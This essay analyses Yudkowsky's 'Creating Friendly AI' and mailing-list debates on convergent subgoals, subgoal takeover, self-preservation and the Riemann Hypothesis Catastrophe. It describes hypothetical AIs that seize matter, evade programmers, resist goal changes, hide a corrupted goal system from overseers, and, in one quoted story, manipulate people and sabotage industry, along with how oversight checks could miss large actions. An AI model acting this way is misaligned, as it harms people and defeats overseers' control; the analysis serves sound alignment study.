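Yudkowsky wrote that a subgoal can be convergent for generic goal systems without being convergent for all of them. The Aldebaran argument assumes that the AI's supergoals "require constant tending and supervision", or at least that the AI can fulfil them more completely by tending them, which is true of many goals but not all.

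His first exception was what he called a once-off goal, which no future event can undo once the AI has achieved it. He specified that this had to include time travel if the AI considered it possible. After achieving such a goal, the AI has no reason to continue existing.

Every available action would then have a desirability of zero, so the AI could not choose between them by its usual method. He thought it would most likely become inactive, fix on a subgoal that the system had failed to cancel, or behave at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". A seed AI that made random changes to its own code would soon destroy itself, unless it was very good at self-repair.

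The exception for once-off goals gives less protection than it seems to. Until the AI succeeds, it has all the usual reasons to survive, improve itself and acquire matter. The sceptic's AI that dismantles the solar system to prove the Riemann Hypothesis has a once-off goal, since a valid proof stays valid, but it does the harm before it finds the proof. An AI that reasons in probabilities may also never be completely sure it has succeeded. If it is 99.9999 per cent confident in its proof, checking once more still has a small positive value, and on the resource argument that is enough reason to acquire more matter.

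A supergoal can also contradict a usually convergent subgoal. Yudkowsky gave the example of a mind that would not form a subgoal of survival because its explicit supergoal was to terminate itself.

He conjectured that any specific goal system must have some subgoals that are not convergent. He suspected that this was a theorem, although he said he usually distrusted mathematics. The conjecture is plausible because plans become more specialised as they approach their end. Many different AIs would start by getting more computing power, but an AI whose goal is to make a cheesecake would eventually need subgoals that involve cheese.

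Yudkowsky did not prove the conjecture, and there is at least one possible counterexample. An AI whose only supergoal was to have as much computing power as possible might only need to do things that other AIs would also find useful. In a footnote, he made the weaker claim that the conjecture holds for the vast majority of supergoals. He suggested showing this by calculating the average ratio of convergent to non-convergent decisions across the population of goal systems.

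To calculate an average, however, one needs a way to count possible goal systems and weight each one, which Yudkowsky did not give. He also did not estimate what share of supergoals he meant in his main claim, that convergent subgoals arise under "multiple possible supergoals."

### Traffic, cheesecake and self-destruction

Three of the goals Yudkowsky mentioned are useful for testing his list of subgoals: keeping a city's traffic flowing, building one 200-foot cheesecake, and ending oneself. He did not work through the list for different supergoals himself.

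Traffic needs attention every day, so it fits the Aldebaran argument well. In Yudkowsky's example, a traffic-control AI reasons that to prevent congestion it must be good at modelling it, which requires at least 512 gigabytes of memory and a certain efficiency of thought. It therefore welcomes programmers who rewrite its code to make it more efficient. If someone who hated the AI removed a gigabyte, the AI would see a threat to its traffic model but would have no immediate reason to see a personal attack.

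Whether the AI would also convert the city into computronium depends on exactly what it values. If it only dislikes congestion, an empty city is ideal. If it also values people getting places on time, it has to keep the travellers alive, though it could still take anything that doesn't affect their journeys. Yudkowsky gave a smaller-scale warning that an AI that considers congestion bad in itself might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, because it had never occurred to the AI that this was bad.

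In the cheesecake example, what the AI does after building the cheesecake depends on how its supergoal is worded. If the supergoal is that somebody should at some time have built a 200-foot cheesecake, it is a once-off goal, and the AI can stop when the cheesecake is finished. If the supergoal is that such a cheesecake should exist, the AI has to keep it cold and stop people from eating it for as long as it can. During construction, the AI would behave in much the same way under either wording. It would study engineering and dairy farming, improve its own abilities, and stay on good terms with its suppliers for as long as it needed them.

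An AI that wants only one cheesecake would still have a reason to use more and more resources. The formula multiplies the value of success by its probability, and more machinery can always make it a little more likely that the AI gets the cake or keeps it safe.

Self-destruction is meant to be the clear exception, and it is one for a program that can simply delete itself. The exception is less clear if the programmers keep restoring the AI from backups, because it would then have reasons to learn how the backups worked, get better at evading its programmers, and perhaps seek allies or destroy equipment. It would also resist any attempt to remove its wish to die, since without that wish it would go on living. This AI would want to keep its goal without wanting to survive, although the two usually go together.

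The table sets out the results. It omits aesthetic perception, because Yudkowsky said too little about it to apply the test.

| Subgoal | Keep traffic flowing | Build one 200-foot cheesecake | End oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future mind with the same goal | Yes, indefinitely | Until the cake is built, or for ever if it must be kept | No |
| Self-enhancement and curiosity | Yes | Yes, for the same period | Only if ending itself is difficult |
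| Preserving the supergoal | Yes, if the AI is certain of it | Yes, for the same period | Yes, until the end |
| Converting other matter | Yes, apart from what traffic requires | Yes, if it makes success at all likelier | Only if someone might prevent or reverse its death |
| Reciprocal alliance | While people are rough equals | While people are rough equals | Only if it needs help |

None of the subgoals holds unconditionally for all three supergoals, which agrees with Yudkowsky's statement that the generic case assumes goals of a particular kind. But slightly rewording the cheesecake goal, or adding a programmer with a backup, is enough to bring back many of the subgoals.

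### "Not a killer problem"

Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He argued that a subgoal's convergence is an interesting fact about the range of possible minds, but gives the subgoal no "magical powers" in any particular mind. A Friendly AI might well see that more computronium would be useful, but it would reject making computronium out of people because it would judge the whole plan by its effect on Friendliness.

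This verdict applies only to an AI that is already Friendly and stays Friendly. Yudkowsky thought the danger from any other AI was very great. He called the convergence of the computronium subgoal the primary reason to make sure that the first AI to reach superintelligence is Friendly. The verdict also holds only if the AI never values a subgoal beyond its contribution to the supergoal, which several people on the mailing lists doubted.

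He thought the concept of convergence was useful in three ways, one of which was prediction. In what he called a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, an AI stops wanting to be Friendly and loses the ability to correct the error. Nobody could know in advance what such an AI would want, but convergence makes it possible to predict some of what it would do. In his glossary entry for an unFriendly AI, he predicted that one far above human intelligence would exterminate humanity and take people apart "for spare atoms".

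If self-enhancement and curiosity are useful for almost anything, they are useful for Friendliness, so programmers don't have to change the design to justify them.

Finally, it helps programmers decide where a young AI needs warnings. Yudkowsky used "injunction" for a planning rule that an AI follows even when its own view of the situation suggests otherwise, such as never attacking a human. He thought of injunctions as a way to inform the AI rather than to restrain a rebellious will. In his comparison with dieting, the AI doesn't crave the cookie, and the injunction is there so that it knows about the calories.

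Convergent subgoals are good candidates for such rules because their benefits may be easier to see than their harms. A young AI might work out that extra matter would be useful before it understood what was wrong with taking it. Yudkowsky offered this only as a rough guide, since an AI will not always notice the advantages common to many goals before the harms that matter specifically to Friendliness.

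## Can a subgoal override the goal it serves?

Yudkowsky wrote in the FAQ of *Creating Friendly AI* that the question people asked him most often was probably what would happen if an AI's subgoals overthrew its supergoals. He called this failure a "subgoal stomp".

His everyday examples are of bad planning. One person puts on their shoes before their socks. Another, building a tower of blocks, needs one more for the top and takes it from the bottom, which brings down the tower the block was for.

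An AI with a cleanly causal goal system would not treat taking the bottom block as desirable if it foresaw that the tower would collapse. If an AI with this goal system takes the block, either it failed to predict the collapse or its programmers never gave it the goal of having a tower. Yudkowsky used one story to discuss both possibilities.

### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

In the sceptic's story, an AI turns the solar system into computronium to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Yudkowsky named this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and recalled first hearing this version, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. The wiki entry *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also says only that the idea possibly began with Minsky. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just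 solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude in November 2026.

A Friendly AI would attempt the proof because somebody had asked for it, and granting people's requests is part of Friendliness. The proof would be a subgoal of granting the request, and extra computing power would be a subgoal of the proof. Dismantling the solar system for computing power would defeat almost everything the AI cared about, probably including the request, because the person who made it would be dead.

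Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. The AI might have the right supergoal but not look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would kill people. Or the programmers might have made the proof itself the supergoal, in which case the AI could foresee every death and still go ahead. More intelligence would help in the first case, but in the second it would only make the AI better at pursuing the proof.

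### Knowing when to think harder

An AI cannot work out all the consequences of everything it does. Yudkowsky used the term "predictive horizon" for how far ahead it looks before a given action and how much computing power it spends doing so. He illustrated the difficulty with an AI that knows injuring people is bad but might still drop a refrigerator on someone.

To avoid this, the AI has to know that heavy objects fall and injure the people they hit, and it needs enough computing power and intelligence to apply that knowledge. It must also realise that dropping a refrigerator deserves more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. If it gives both actions the same brief check, it will miss the danger, however Friendly it is and however much it knows about gravity.

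Yudkowsky was not sure that an early AI would be as good as people are at recognising which actions need a second look. He thought recognition took the human brain little computing effort because its roughly hundred trillion connections work in parallel. He imagined an AI running on 32 processors, each performing two billion steps a second, that would be much faster than a person at a chain of reasoning but might be several orders of magnitude worse at spotting dangerous actions. He thought the AI could probably make up the difference by improving its own rules of thumb, as Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done, but he admitted he could be wrong.

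He proposed checking for mistakes in layers. The AI would look for local problems while devising a plan. When the plan was complete, it would check whether the plan might have large or irreversible effects. If so, it would use much more computation to find out what those effects were and whether they were bad.

For the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, Yudkowsky thought a crude test would be enough to trigger the longer check. The AI could estimate how many grams of matter its plan would affect. The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so any sensible threshold would catch a plan to convert it. Exceeding the threshold would give the AI a reason to look further, though it wouldn't show that the plan was bad, and the AI would then find the people. Other plans would need other tests, because a few grams of a dangerous virus could kill a great many people without coming near the threshold.

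He conceded that checking a finished plan only partly makes up for ignoring a problem while devising it. He regarded the layers as an interim measure until the AI had enough general intelligence to avoid such mistakes by itself.

A large action could also escape the check because the AI never considered it as a single action. Yudkowsky called this "autonomic blindness". His example was an AI that damages its entire memory through a million small decisions, each affecting 64 kilobytes. Together they affect about 64 gigabytes, but a rule covering only decisions that affect a gigabyte or more would miss them all. A test based on grams has the same weakness if the AI converts matter through many small decisions and never adds them up.

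He did not expect any AI capable of harming even one person to have this flaw, but his policy was to plan for bad cases he thought unlikely. He suggested sampling the small decisions at random to look for unexpected patterns. Another option was to make every real-world action pass through a single conscious check, although this might slow the AI down badly.

Yudkowsky also argued that any AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see that doing so was unfriendly. This is plausible if foresight improves along with engineering ability. But his own comparison between processors and brains is a reason to think they might improve at different rates. An AI could be much better than people at designing machines but worse at noticing which designs were dangerous.

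### Would small errors come first?

A shortsighted plan is what Yudkowsky called a "non-malicious mistake", in which an AI fails to achieve its supergoals but does not change them. He considered such mistakes among the least frightening failures of Friendliness because the AI would want to correct them. An AI that dropped a refrigerator on someone would regard the result as bad, trace the reasoning that led to it, and change that reasoning to make similar accidents less likely.

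This reassurance works only if smaller mistakes come first, since nobody could learn from the destruction of the solar system. Yudkowsky expected that they would. He guessed that programmers would see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that counted as a failure of Friendliness, several dozen unrecoverable crashes before a mistake that made the AI stop wanting to be Friendly, and several dozen blatant mistakes of that last kind before one that nobody noticed. If they had never seen a mistake destroy an AI's Friendliness, they could be fairly confident that it had never happened. He added that they could then estimate a low probability, but that this did not entitle them to relax.

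These numbers did not come from observing any AI. The argument also assumes that a weak AI will reveal the faults that would matter in a powerful one. An AI with no machinery might have a blind spot about dismantling planets that goes unnoticed for years, because it could not try to dismantle one. In a hard takeoff, the programmers would have little time to observe errors of intermediate size.

He also suggested that an AI powerful enough to do damage but not yet intelligent enough to avoid it could hold off from dangerous actions for hours, weeks or years, until its software or hardware improved. People often can't wait because they are competing with others who take risks. An AI with rivals might have the same problem, so the suggestion fits best with his forecast that a single seed AI would get far ahead of everyone else.

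Yudkowsky also described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which all these reassurances could fail together. A young, self-modifying AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its goal system, and the programmers do not notice. The AI is still too limited to find the error by examining its own code, but it is clever enough to hide the problem. Since it no longer wants to be Friendly, it has no reason to report what has happened.

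He treated each part of the scenario as something to prevent. Programmers could make it harder for one error to destroy the whole goal system, improve error detection, and help the AI inspect itself earlier. While the AI was still Friendly, they could also work with it to make it harder for a later version to conceal a fault.

### The proof as a supergoal

None of these checks would stop an AI whose only supergoal was to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. It could measure the matter involved, look far enough ahead and correctly predict that everyone would die, but it would find no conflict between the plan and its supergoal.

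Yudkowsky thought that building an AI whose only supergoal is to find a proof would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and would break his rule against turning the programmers' subgoals into supergoals. People want a proof because somebody will read it, and they do not want it enough to kill six billion people. An AI told only to find a proof is not given either of those facts.

Acquiring computronium serves the only goal this AI has, so no subgoal overrides a supergoal within the AI. The subgoal does stomp on the programmers' goals, because they wanted a proof for the benefit of people and built a machine that pursues the proof at people's expense. The Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* describes Minsky's example in much the same way, as an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis that takes over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

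Few people would propose giving an AI a mathematical problem as its sole purpose, but Yudkowsky often met subtler versions of the same mistake. People who worried about controlling AIs would suggest making something they considered important a supergoal, believing this would make it more secure. He thought they were generalising from human psychology. People are good at persuading themselves that an exception applies, so they are more likely to keep an absolute promise than one that allows exceptions, and they come to see any dependence on circumstances as a loophole.

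Making a rule absolute doesn't help an AI that isn't tempted to break it. In Yudkowsky's view, doing so only makes the AI less able to tell when the rule no longer serves its purpose.

Yudkowsky preferred to derive all of an AI's other goals from Friendliness, so a great deal depends on specifying that supergoal correctly. If the programmers' account of Friendliness left out something people value, a perfectly executed plan could destroy it and still pass every layer of checking. The only remedy would be the AI's ability to correct its own supergoals.

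### Force of habit

Some people thought a subgoal might gradually override its supergoal through habit. If an AI often finds it useful to do X, it will collect shortcuts and rules of thumb for doing X. Those shortcuts might outlast the reason for them, or lead the AI to do X when X damages the supergoal. Yudkowsky called this "habituation".

He noticed that the people who raised the problem usually chose something like personal survival for X. Humans evolved to value their own survival for its own sake, so he suspected that these people were imagining a human in the AI's place. To avoid this, he made up an error that no human would make. Every evening for eight weeks, at some point between 6:22 and 6:53, a programmer asks an AI for the time. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI replies that it is 6:13 because it has got into the habit of starting its answer with a six.

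The AI in this example still wants to give the right time and doesn't value the number six for itself, so by its own standards the habit is a fault. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would try to prevent any harmful habit it could foresee and understand. It could record which subgoal each shortcut was meant to serve, and drop the shortcut when that subgoal no longer applied. It could also predict when its habits would mislead it and, with fast hardware, quickly check actions that a person would perform by reflex.

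Much depends on whether the AI can foresee the habit's effects. For eight weeks, whenever the programmer asked the time, the answer began with a six. To foresee the mistake, the AI would need to know that the shortcut worked only because the programmer always asked during the same hour. It could work this out if it had kept a record of why it adopted the shortcut, but it might have no such record if it had merely absorbed a pattern.

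In a footnote, Yudkowsky made an exception for habits that affect how an AI modifies its own goal system. He accepted that these could cause a catastrophic failure of Friendliness. An AI that gives the wrong time still wants to give the right one, but if it carelessly approves a change to its goals, it may no longer want to undo that change. He said an AI should always examine such decisions consciously and look very far ahead, and that letting them become habitual was already a mistake.

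### What if curiosity is more interesting?

People often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that is curious because curiosity serves Friendliness might come to find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness, and replace Friendliness with curiosity. He replied that this made sense for a human but was "total gibberish" for an AI, and that the problem was the word "interesting".

A subgoal such as curiosity might override the goal it serves through something like pleasure. A person solving a chess problem feels tension build up and then release, and comes to enjoy solving problems. If an AI had similar pulses of positive feedback, and they became linked to curiosity, its thoughts about curiosity might grow stronger until they took over. Or the AI might start choosing whatever it expected to bring more pulses.

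Yudkowsky answered that his design contained no such pulses. The AI would reward and correct parts of itself deliberately, as a means to its goals. If it got distracted while crossing a room and slipped on a banana peel, it would give less priority to the processes that had distracted it and more to those that had suggested watching the floor. Even if its thoughts could vary in strength, a thought's strength would not help it become a supergoal, because the AI would decide that by desirability.

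"Interesting" might also mean a second measure of value, separate from desirability, that the AI used when changing its supergoals. Yudkowsky asked where this measure was supposed to have come from, and how the AI had come to base such an important decision on it.

Some objectors went further and claimed that whatever a mind uses to recognize success must become its real goal. They imagined an AI with a counter of goals achieved, which would consume whole solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. Yudkowsky replied that if an indicator always replaced the thing it indicated, the AI's belief about the counter would replace the counter, and the replacements would never end. He also pointed out that the AI would judge any future by its present supergoals, so it would regard a future with an enormous number in the counter and nothing else accomplished as a malfunction.

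These replies show that a mind can avoid confusing its goals with its signals of success, but not that every mind will. A designer might well build in a separate measure of value to help an AI learn, which would answer Yudkowsky's question about where one could come from. In his glossary, he mentioned a real case from about fifteen years earlier, in which part of the program Eurisko cheated by assigning value to itself.

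### Instinct or reasoning?

Even an AI with a clean design might decide to abandon that design. People kept telling Yudkowsky that an AI would turn any useful behaviour into an instinct, because instincts are more efficient. He answered with the example of retaliation, which he chose because it was easy to explain and easy to recognise as human. He thought a Friendly AI should never retaliate against anyone.

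A person who gets punched on the nose immediately wants to punch back. A young AI would feel no such urge, and might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew that people usually act for a reason, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should sometimes punch itself on the nose.

Hitting back would be a remarkable thing for the AI to invent. It would have to realise that the attacker meant harm, that two people can oppose each other like chess players, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Until it understood the last of these, injuring the attacker would serve none of its goals.

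Yudkowsky estimated that once the AI had worked all this out, it might take a tenth or a hundredth of a second to repeat the reasoning from the supergoal to the right response. The AI would not need a desire for revenge, and it could still notice when retaliating was a bad idea.

He gave two reasons why people have an instinct instead. First, evolution can build a reflex in small steps, but not abstract knowledge, and the urge to retaliate appeared long before general intelligence. Second, human neurons are slow, firing at most about 200 times a second, so people have to prepare some responses in advance. An AI's processors would perform sequential steps millions of times faster, so an extra step at the start of a thought would barely slow it down.

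A more mature AI could rewrite its own code to make retaliation an instinct or even a supergoal. Yudkowsky guessed that this would make retaliation between 0.01 and 1 per cent faster, because most of the work would go into controlling the AI's movements or deciding what to say. But the AI would then sometimes retaliate when doing so conflicted with its present goals. It would judge the rewrite by those goals, so he thought it would almost certainly reject the change.

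Suppose, using invented figures, that a justified retaliation has a value of 10 to the AI, that acting on instinct adds 0.1 because it is faster, and that an unjustified retaliation has a value of −1,000. If the AI never retaliates wrongly when it reasons, the instinct is worth having only if it misfires less than about once in 10,000 times.

The AI has to estimate for itself how often the instinct to retaliate would misfire. If it fails to think of the situations in which retaliation would be disastrous, its estimate will be too low and it may adopt the instinct after all. The value of its refusal also depends on its goals. An AI that cares only about traffic would keep retaliation subordinate to traffic for the same reason that a Friendly AI would keep it subordinate to Friendliness.

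The argument also assumes that an instinct can arise only if the AI decides to create one. This is true of a cleanly causal goal system, but in an associative one, the AI could come to value an often useful behaviour for its own sake without ever considering the drawbacks.

Yudkowsky qualified his claim about speed by noting that an extra step is negligible if the AI takes it once, at the start of a thought, but can become very noticeable inside a loop that runs repeatedly. An AI would therefore gain the most from dropping its checks in small, constantly repeated decisions, where autonomic blindness is also most likely.

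## Why did mailing-list critics expect subgoals to take over?

Yudkowsky's critics on the Extropians list expected an intelligent AI to examine the goal its makers had given it and then put something else first, such as its own survival or its curiosity. They seldom worried about shortsighted plans. Yudkowsky tried out many of his replies on the list before *Creating Friendly AI* existed, and he was still defending them there eight months after it came out.

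### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In early September 2000, a member who wrote as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to people. He said that in the AI's place he would probably feel that lesser minds were exploiting him when he could be out exploring. Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that this was how an evolved human would feel. He argued that people are quick to notice exploitation because noticing it helped their ancestors, and an AI would have no such ancestors. He added that if all supergoals were ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

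Some critics thought the AI might find something better to do than serve people. Emlyn O'Regan argued that human requests would seem banal or idiotic to a superintelligence, and that a seed AI could hardly become superintelligent without its own drive for enlightenment. When Zero Powers made a similar point about curiosity, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would seek knowledge to grant people's wishes better, and would not need to enjoy doing so.

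Hal Finney saw a problem with expecting an AI to choose its own goals, because choosing requires ranking the options, and a ranking already implies a goal. He compared the idea to proving one's own axioms. Yudkowsky asked whether, in that case, there was any problem. Finney thought there was one for the programmers, because he could not see what would guide the AI if they ever switched off the structure that had directed it early on.

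On 14 September 2000, Yudkowsky recalled that two years earlier he had thought an AI needed no initial goals and could start with interim ones while it looked for the meaning of life. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, had objected that a goal can have value for one agent and no one else, so "objective meaning" and "no meaning" were not the only possibilities. By September 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI default goals to use if life had no objective meaning.

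Zero Powers asked what would happen to those defaults once the AI began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied on 6 September that if there was no objective morality, the questions had no answers. In that case, he argued, the AI would have no reason to drop its initial goals until it found better ones, especially as its programmers would have admitted from the start that they could not ultimately justify the initial goals. If there was an objective morality, those goals would "get junked anyway". On 9 September, Zero Powers called this a concession that there was little assurance of a friendly AI.

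He was right about the design as it then stood. Yudkowsky had deliberately left room for a discovery about morality to replace Friendliness, so this could happen without any subgoal overriding it. On 6 November, Yudkowsky admitted that he used to be rather cavalier about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective.

### The brittle supergoal

Yudkowsky thought of a better objection himself. On 28 September, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000), he asked the list to imagine a seed AI whose every task, from playing chess to rewriting its own code, ultimately serves Friendliness.

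Almost nothing the AI does from moment to moment depends on its supergoal. For example, the best chess move is the same for a friendly AI and a hostile one. As the AI gains experience, it learns a lot about chess and programming, but nothing makes it learn more about Friendliness or why Friendliness requires self-improvement. Those parts stay "crystalline and brittle". If nearly all the learned complexity belongs to the subgoals, later, superintelligent versions of the AI might give the subgoals priority.

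In this problem, every subgoal may still be serving its purpose, unlike the habits that *Creating Friendly AI* later analysed, in which a shortcut outlasts its purpose. The danger arises because the system's skills are much more detailed than the statement of what they are for. Yudkowsky asked for a solution in the basic design, with no ad hoc patches. He had one in mind but wanted to see whether anyone else could find it first.

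Dan Fabulich answered that the subgoals probably would take priority, and that this was "a feature, not a bug". He wanted the AI to work out its own goals. If it concluded that the meaning of life was X, he thought X had to be able to overwrite any top-level goal its programmers had given it. He hoped the AI would keep Friendliness in mind while it pursued its true goal, the truth.

In Yudkowsky's terminology, an AI whose true goal is the truth has truth as its supergoal. Friendliness was never the supergoal of the AI Fabulich described, so no subgoal had taken over. Fabulich also treated two kinds of learning as one. An AI that has spent years improving its code knows a lot about code, but this is no evidence that improving code is the meaning of life. Fabulich's reply gives a reason to let an AI correct its supergoal, but not to let whichever part of its mind has grown the most decide the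 correction.

*Creating Friendly AI* answers half of the problem. In a cleanly causal goal system, a goal's influence depends on its desirability, not its complexity. A cook may know far more about ovens than about hunger without valuing ovens above food. Similarly, an AI that judged each proposed rewrite by its present supergoal would have no reason to rank self-improvement higher just because it knew so much about it.

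The brittleness is harder to deal with. An AI can give Friendliness absolute priority and still understand it so crudely that its understanding fails in the first unfamiliar case. Yudkowsky's design gave the AI some practice at being Friendly in the present, and later a reason to treat its supergoal as an approximation that it should improve. Both would help the AI learn more about its supergoal, but neither guarantees that its understanding of Friendliness will keep pace with its other skills.

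SL4 members discussed a related problem that December in a thread called "When Subgoals Attack". *Hive mind Friendliness*, a post that grew out of the thread, quotes a proposal in which a part of the mind working on one subgoal would have its own rough model of Friendliness, but would defer to the whole mind because it correctly believed that the whole had a better one. As quoted, this arrangement helps only if the whole mind does have the better model, and the brittle-supergoal problem puts that in doubt.

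### Does an AI need subgoals at all?

If subgoals were only steps in a plan, the AI would contain nothing that could take over. Yudkowsky told Emlyn on 30 September that subgoals, if they existed at all, were regularities in plans, and that they could form a hierarchy, a network or a loop, whichever best matched reality. On 1 October an unnamed member wrote that an AI might not need subgoals, and that it should have only one top-level goal because several would build in contradictions. That goal could be compound, such as maximising A as long as B stayed above some minimum.

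In the same post, however, the member warned that "make people happy" was far too vague to be the top-level goal, and that the AI needed an algorithm that could rank any possible state of the world. In another unsigned post, from 30 September, the writer described several ways an AI could make people happy. It could put tiny robots in their heads, set them challenges it had rigged for them to win, or set them real challenges that some would fail. The word "friendly" does not determine which it should choose. The writer argued that the AI could not rigorously derive subgoals from a goal unless that goal was fairly precise.

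If the supergoal is vague, as critics complained, the brittle-supergoal problem gets worse. "Get more computing power" is easy to define and measure, while "be friendly" is neither. An AI that cannot tell which of two plans is friendlier can still tell which brings in more computers, so it may end up using the subgoal to decide cases that the supergoal leaves open. Yudkowsky's formula cannot prevent this, because it works only if the AI can tell how far any state fulfils the supergoal.

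Other members doubted that minds had a single top goal. Finney took up Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of agents, each with its own skills and desires. He wrote on 7 September that, on this view, a mind changes its goals when one agent is briefly dominant and locks in its position. A subgoal could take control this way if the part of the mind pursuing it had its own agenda.

Finney asked whether AI designers could do better than evolution had. Robin Hanson thought it tempting to give an AI one abstract goal and a central module that decided how much influence the lower modules got, but he did not think people worked this way. He compared the conscious mind to a public relations department, which makes decisions it does not control look good. When Samantha Atkins argued that an AI would need many conflicting modules to be as flexible as a person, Yudkowsky replied that the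 AI needed to understand such a mind but did not have to be one. His reply answers Finney's worry for an AI with the architecture he wanted, but not for one built as a society of agents.

### A curious AI runs out of matter

Emlyn made the critics' case in the most detail, in a short story posted on 30 September. Its narrator is a superintelligence with the prime directive "Be Friendly!". The narrator's designers had first tried to motivate seed AIs with friendliness and hard work, but none got beyond the level of an insect. Telling them to become more intelligent only confused them. The first method that worked was to build in a reward for satisfying curiosity.

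When the story opens, the AI is bored and wants a bigger brain. It needs the planet's matter, and it reasons that humans would already be using the matter if they really needed it. It isn't allowed to alter their brains without permission, so it looks for a way to get them to move into virtual reality willingly. It decides that people copied into computers aren't really human, and it tests sales campaigns on these copies. The simulations show that people will want virtual reality much more after the campaign than they oppose it now, so the AI gives their future wishes more weight. Finally, it starts sabotaging industry to make the Earth's surface unliveable and opens shops that offer uploading.

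This AI never renounces Friendliness, but it interprets each rule to suit its curiosity, much as a person might rationalise. Yudkowsky answered that his AI would not look for loopholes because it would not want to disobey the spirit of its rules. He said curiosity was a reasonable subgoal of Friendliness and did not need "independent motive force".

This answers the objection for an AI that has curiosity only as a subgoal. But Emlyn's designers had tried that kind of AI and failed, and had turned to a built-in reward because nothing else worked. Yudkowsky assumed that a derived desire to learn would be enough to get a seed AI started, while Emlyn assumed it would not. Nobody on the list could test either assumption, and Eugene Leitl had complained on 24 September that only evidence could settle the serious objections to Yudkowsky's plans.

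### Selection needs no supergoal

Leitl's own main argument was that the first AI to improve itself rapidly would wipe out its competitors and then "radiate", or diversify into many kinds, as animals do when they colonise empty territory. This argument did not depend on any AI's goals. On 27 September, Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make this behaviour a good subgoal. He argued that it would not serve Friendliness, survival or happiness, and thought it plausible only for an AI with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify to its own detriment.

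The novelist Damien Broderick replied the same day that Yudkowsky must be assuming either that superintelligences would never copy themselves or that they would check their copies perfectly forever. Leitl developed the point on 2 October, arguing that wherever things copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited, those that copy most successfully become more common. A superintelligence that stayed in one place would limit its influence. If it sent copies to distant places, it would create a population, and the copies could begin to differ.

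Yudkowsky's question does not rebut this argument. Suppose a million copies of an AI all have Friendliness as their supergoal, and an error makes one of them value reproduction instead. Its descendants could multiply even if none of the other copies valued reproduction. A tendency to gather resources could then come to dominate the population without a subgoal overriding a supergoal in any individual mind.

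Jason Joel Thompson had made a similar argument on 19 September, saying that the only fundamental selection pressure was to stay alive and that anything good at staying alive would still be around, friendly or not. He also listed self-interest and the re-examination of arbitrary limits as forces that might push an AI away from Friendliness. The distinction between subgoals and supergoals deals well with those two forces, since an AI has no interests apart from its goals and no reason to regard its supergoal as a limit, but it doesn't address selection pressure.

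One could reply to Leitl that an AI foreseeing the problem would have reason to make few copies, check them carefully and stop any that went wrong, and that it might have such a head start that no mutant could catch up. Leitl knew of these arguments but thought they required "lots of complex assumptions", including a design too brittle to mutate successfully and copies that never interfered with one another.

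### Shared means and universal ends

The argument resumed in the thread "Ethics is knowable" on 7 June 2001, a week before version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky begged members to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. This reminded Max More of Kant, who separated commands that hold only if one wants something from commands that hold unconditionally.

Convergent subgoals are shared means that are easy to mistake for universal ends, and Yudkowsky complained that people kept doing this. One example is concluding that every AI will value survival for itself because nearly every AI has a reason to survive. Several critics of Yudkowsky's AI had reasoned along these lines. Samantha Atkins wrote in October 2000 that for most living things friendliness is a subgoal of survival, and that making it the top goal would get most minds killed. In February 2002, John K Clark said that the goal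 hierarchy would not matter unless an AI felt that its continued existence was intrinsically better than oblivion. Yudkowsky questioned the word "intrinsically". An AI can prefer to go on existing purely as a means to its goals.

On 8 June, Finney objected that people are often wrong about their own motives. This objection is more fundamental, because it concerns whether anyone can tell supergoals from subgoals. As evidence, he cited Hanson's work on why people believe that even the poor should have good health care, which suggested that people's real reasons differ from the ones they give. Finney doubted that there were any supergoals beyond survival and spreading one's genes, and suspected that everything else was a strategy for achieving them.

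Yudkowsky replied later that day that music could be either a subgoal or a supergoal for a man who thinks he loves it for itself. If an unconscious urge to attract women is actually steering him, music is a subgoal. If he has no such urge, and musical ancestors simply had more children, music is a supergoal, regardless of why the love of it evolved.

The distinction is Yudkowsky's, though the example of music is not. It refutes the claim that everything comes down to genes, and it means that Finney's question has a definite answer in principle. But it doesn't provide a way to find that answer by examining a mind, and Finney's point was that the mind's own report is unreliable. Programmers could inspect an AI's goals if they were written in its code in a readable form, but if the AI had learned them, the programmers might be no better able to identify them than the man in the music example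 is to identify his own.

Finney agreed with Yudkowsky on the point that started the quarrel. He thought it was valid to criticise anyone who simply assumed that a subgoal would override a supergoal, and that this criticism could be made using the ordinary meanings of the words.

A week later, Lee Corbin gave an example of someone deliberately treating a means as an end. In his later years, the physicist Richard Feynman adopted the motto "Tuva or bust", after a remote region in Asia he longed to visit. Corbin thought Feynman was confusing himself on purpose. If pressed, Feynman would have admitted that he wanted to go for what he would do and learn there, but until then his nervous system would treat Tuva as a supergoal. Yudkowsky's ideal AI would always be ready to explain why it wanted something. The example shows that a mind can work quite well without asking itself why, and the critics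 feared that an AI would do the same.

### The reinforcement learner

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg described the same matter in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from signals of how well it is doing. The agent adjusts its policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to get as much value as possible. On 8 June, Sandberg wrote that maximising value was the supergoal, and that subgoals were the local aims the policy set up, such as going through a door. Some subgoals came from a primary signal and others from secondary signals. He saw no contradiction with Yudkowsky's view.

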